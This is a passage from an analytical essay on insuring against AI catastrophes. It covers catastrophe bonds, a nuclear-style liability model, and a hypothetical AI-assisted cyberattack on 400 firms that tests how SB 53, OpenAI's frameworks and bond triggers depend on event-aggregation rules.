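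Another reader objected that the worst AI catastrophes would leave no courts to award damages and no industry to measure. The objection is right about the most extreme cases, but it isn't a reason to leave smaller ones uninsured, just as earthquake insurance is useful even though it wouldn't help after an asteroid strike.

Investors also like hurricane bonds because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors could lose money on the bond and on their shares at the same time. At least one manager of catastrophe bonds, Icosa Investments, had already stayed out of cyber bonds for this reason. Reti and Weil reply that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. But if an investor held $10 million of bonds with a 12% coupon and bet the same amount against technology shares, a 10% rise in the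 shares would lose the investor $1 million of the $1.2 million coupon. Investors who need that protection will demand a higher coupon.

The correlation would at least not endanger the payout, because the collateral would already be in safe assets.

Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative, because it would suggest that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors demanded a high return on the early cyber bonds partly because the bonds were unfamiliar and hard to resell. A failed sale of AI bonds might reflect these same concerns more than the risk from AI.

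### The nuclear model

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model instead. American law requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds one operator's coverage, all of them contribute to the cost. Trout would make AI developers liable, up to a fixed limit, for catastrophic accidents even if they had not been negligent, and would require them to insure against that liability. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of its suppliers or customers to sue.

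Trout's definition covers events that could easily have caused a catastrophe as well as those that did. Because it includes near misses, it is closer to WHO's early warnings than to a bond that pays after a storm. Trout expects insurers to behave somewhat like regulators, by studying how accidents might happen and monitoring the developers they cover.

Making one party liable would prevent many disputes over who should pay, but it works better for reactors than for AI models. When a reactor leaks radiation, the reactor and its operator are easy to identify. Responsibility is harder to assign when a criminal uses several models in one attack, or a copy that someone else has modified. Limiting liability also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above the limit.

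### One attack on 400 firms

A hypothetical case shows how these thresholds would work together. A gang uses an AI model to find a flaw in a payroll program and breaks into 400 American firms, 200 on one day and 200 ten days later. Each firm loses $3 million, for a total of $1.2 billion, and nobody dies.

Suppose insurance covers half of each firm's loss, so that insured losses come to $600 million. One insurer covers 200 of the firms, 100 from each wave, and has to pay $300 million. Three bonds might apply:

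- An indemnity bond starts to pay when the insurer loses $200 million in one event, and pays in full at $300 million.
- An industry-loss bond starts to pay when all insurers together lose $500 million in one event, and pays in full at $1 billion.
- A parametric bond pays if a large cloud provider is out of service for more than 12 hours.

The table compares these with SB 53 and with OpenAI's two frameworks, depending on how many events the attack counts as:

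| Threshold | One event | Two events | 400 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity bond | Pays in full | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Industry-loss bond | Pays 20% | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Parametric bond | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| SB 53's $1 billion | Exceeded | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, $1 billion | Exceeded | Not met | Not met |
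| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, hundreds of billions | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The result depends on the aggregation rule in four of the six rows, although the damage is the same in every column. The parametric bond pays nothing because the cloud providers kept working. The *Preparedness Framework*'s harm threshold is so high that it would take 167 such attacks to reach $200 billion. OpenAI might still have to act if the model had crossed one of the framework's capability thresholds.

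SB 53's condition about human intervention would exclude the attack from the law's definition if the gang had directed each break-in, even if the attack counted as a single incident.

Existing aggregation rules differ on whether this case is one event or two. A 72-hour clause would make it two, because the waves came ten days apart. The CMC would probably call it one, since the gang, the methods and the approximate timing were the same. It would probably also count as one under the wording that Larry Silverstein's broker used for the World Trade Center, which grouped losses from a series of similar causes.

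Now suppose 400 unrelated criminals each used the same AI model to rob one firm during the year. Most of the CMC's reasons for grouping the retail attacks would no longer apply, because the attackers and dates would differ. This case may be more realistic for AI, since a model that can help one gang can help many others.

A developer covered by an AI catastrophe bond could then want the thefts to count as one event so that the bond paid out, but as 400 incidents so that they stayed below California's threshold.
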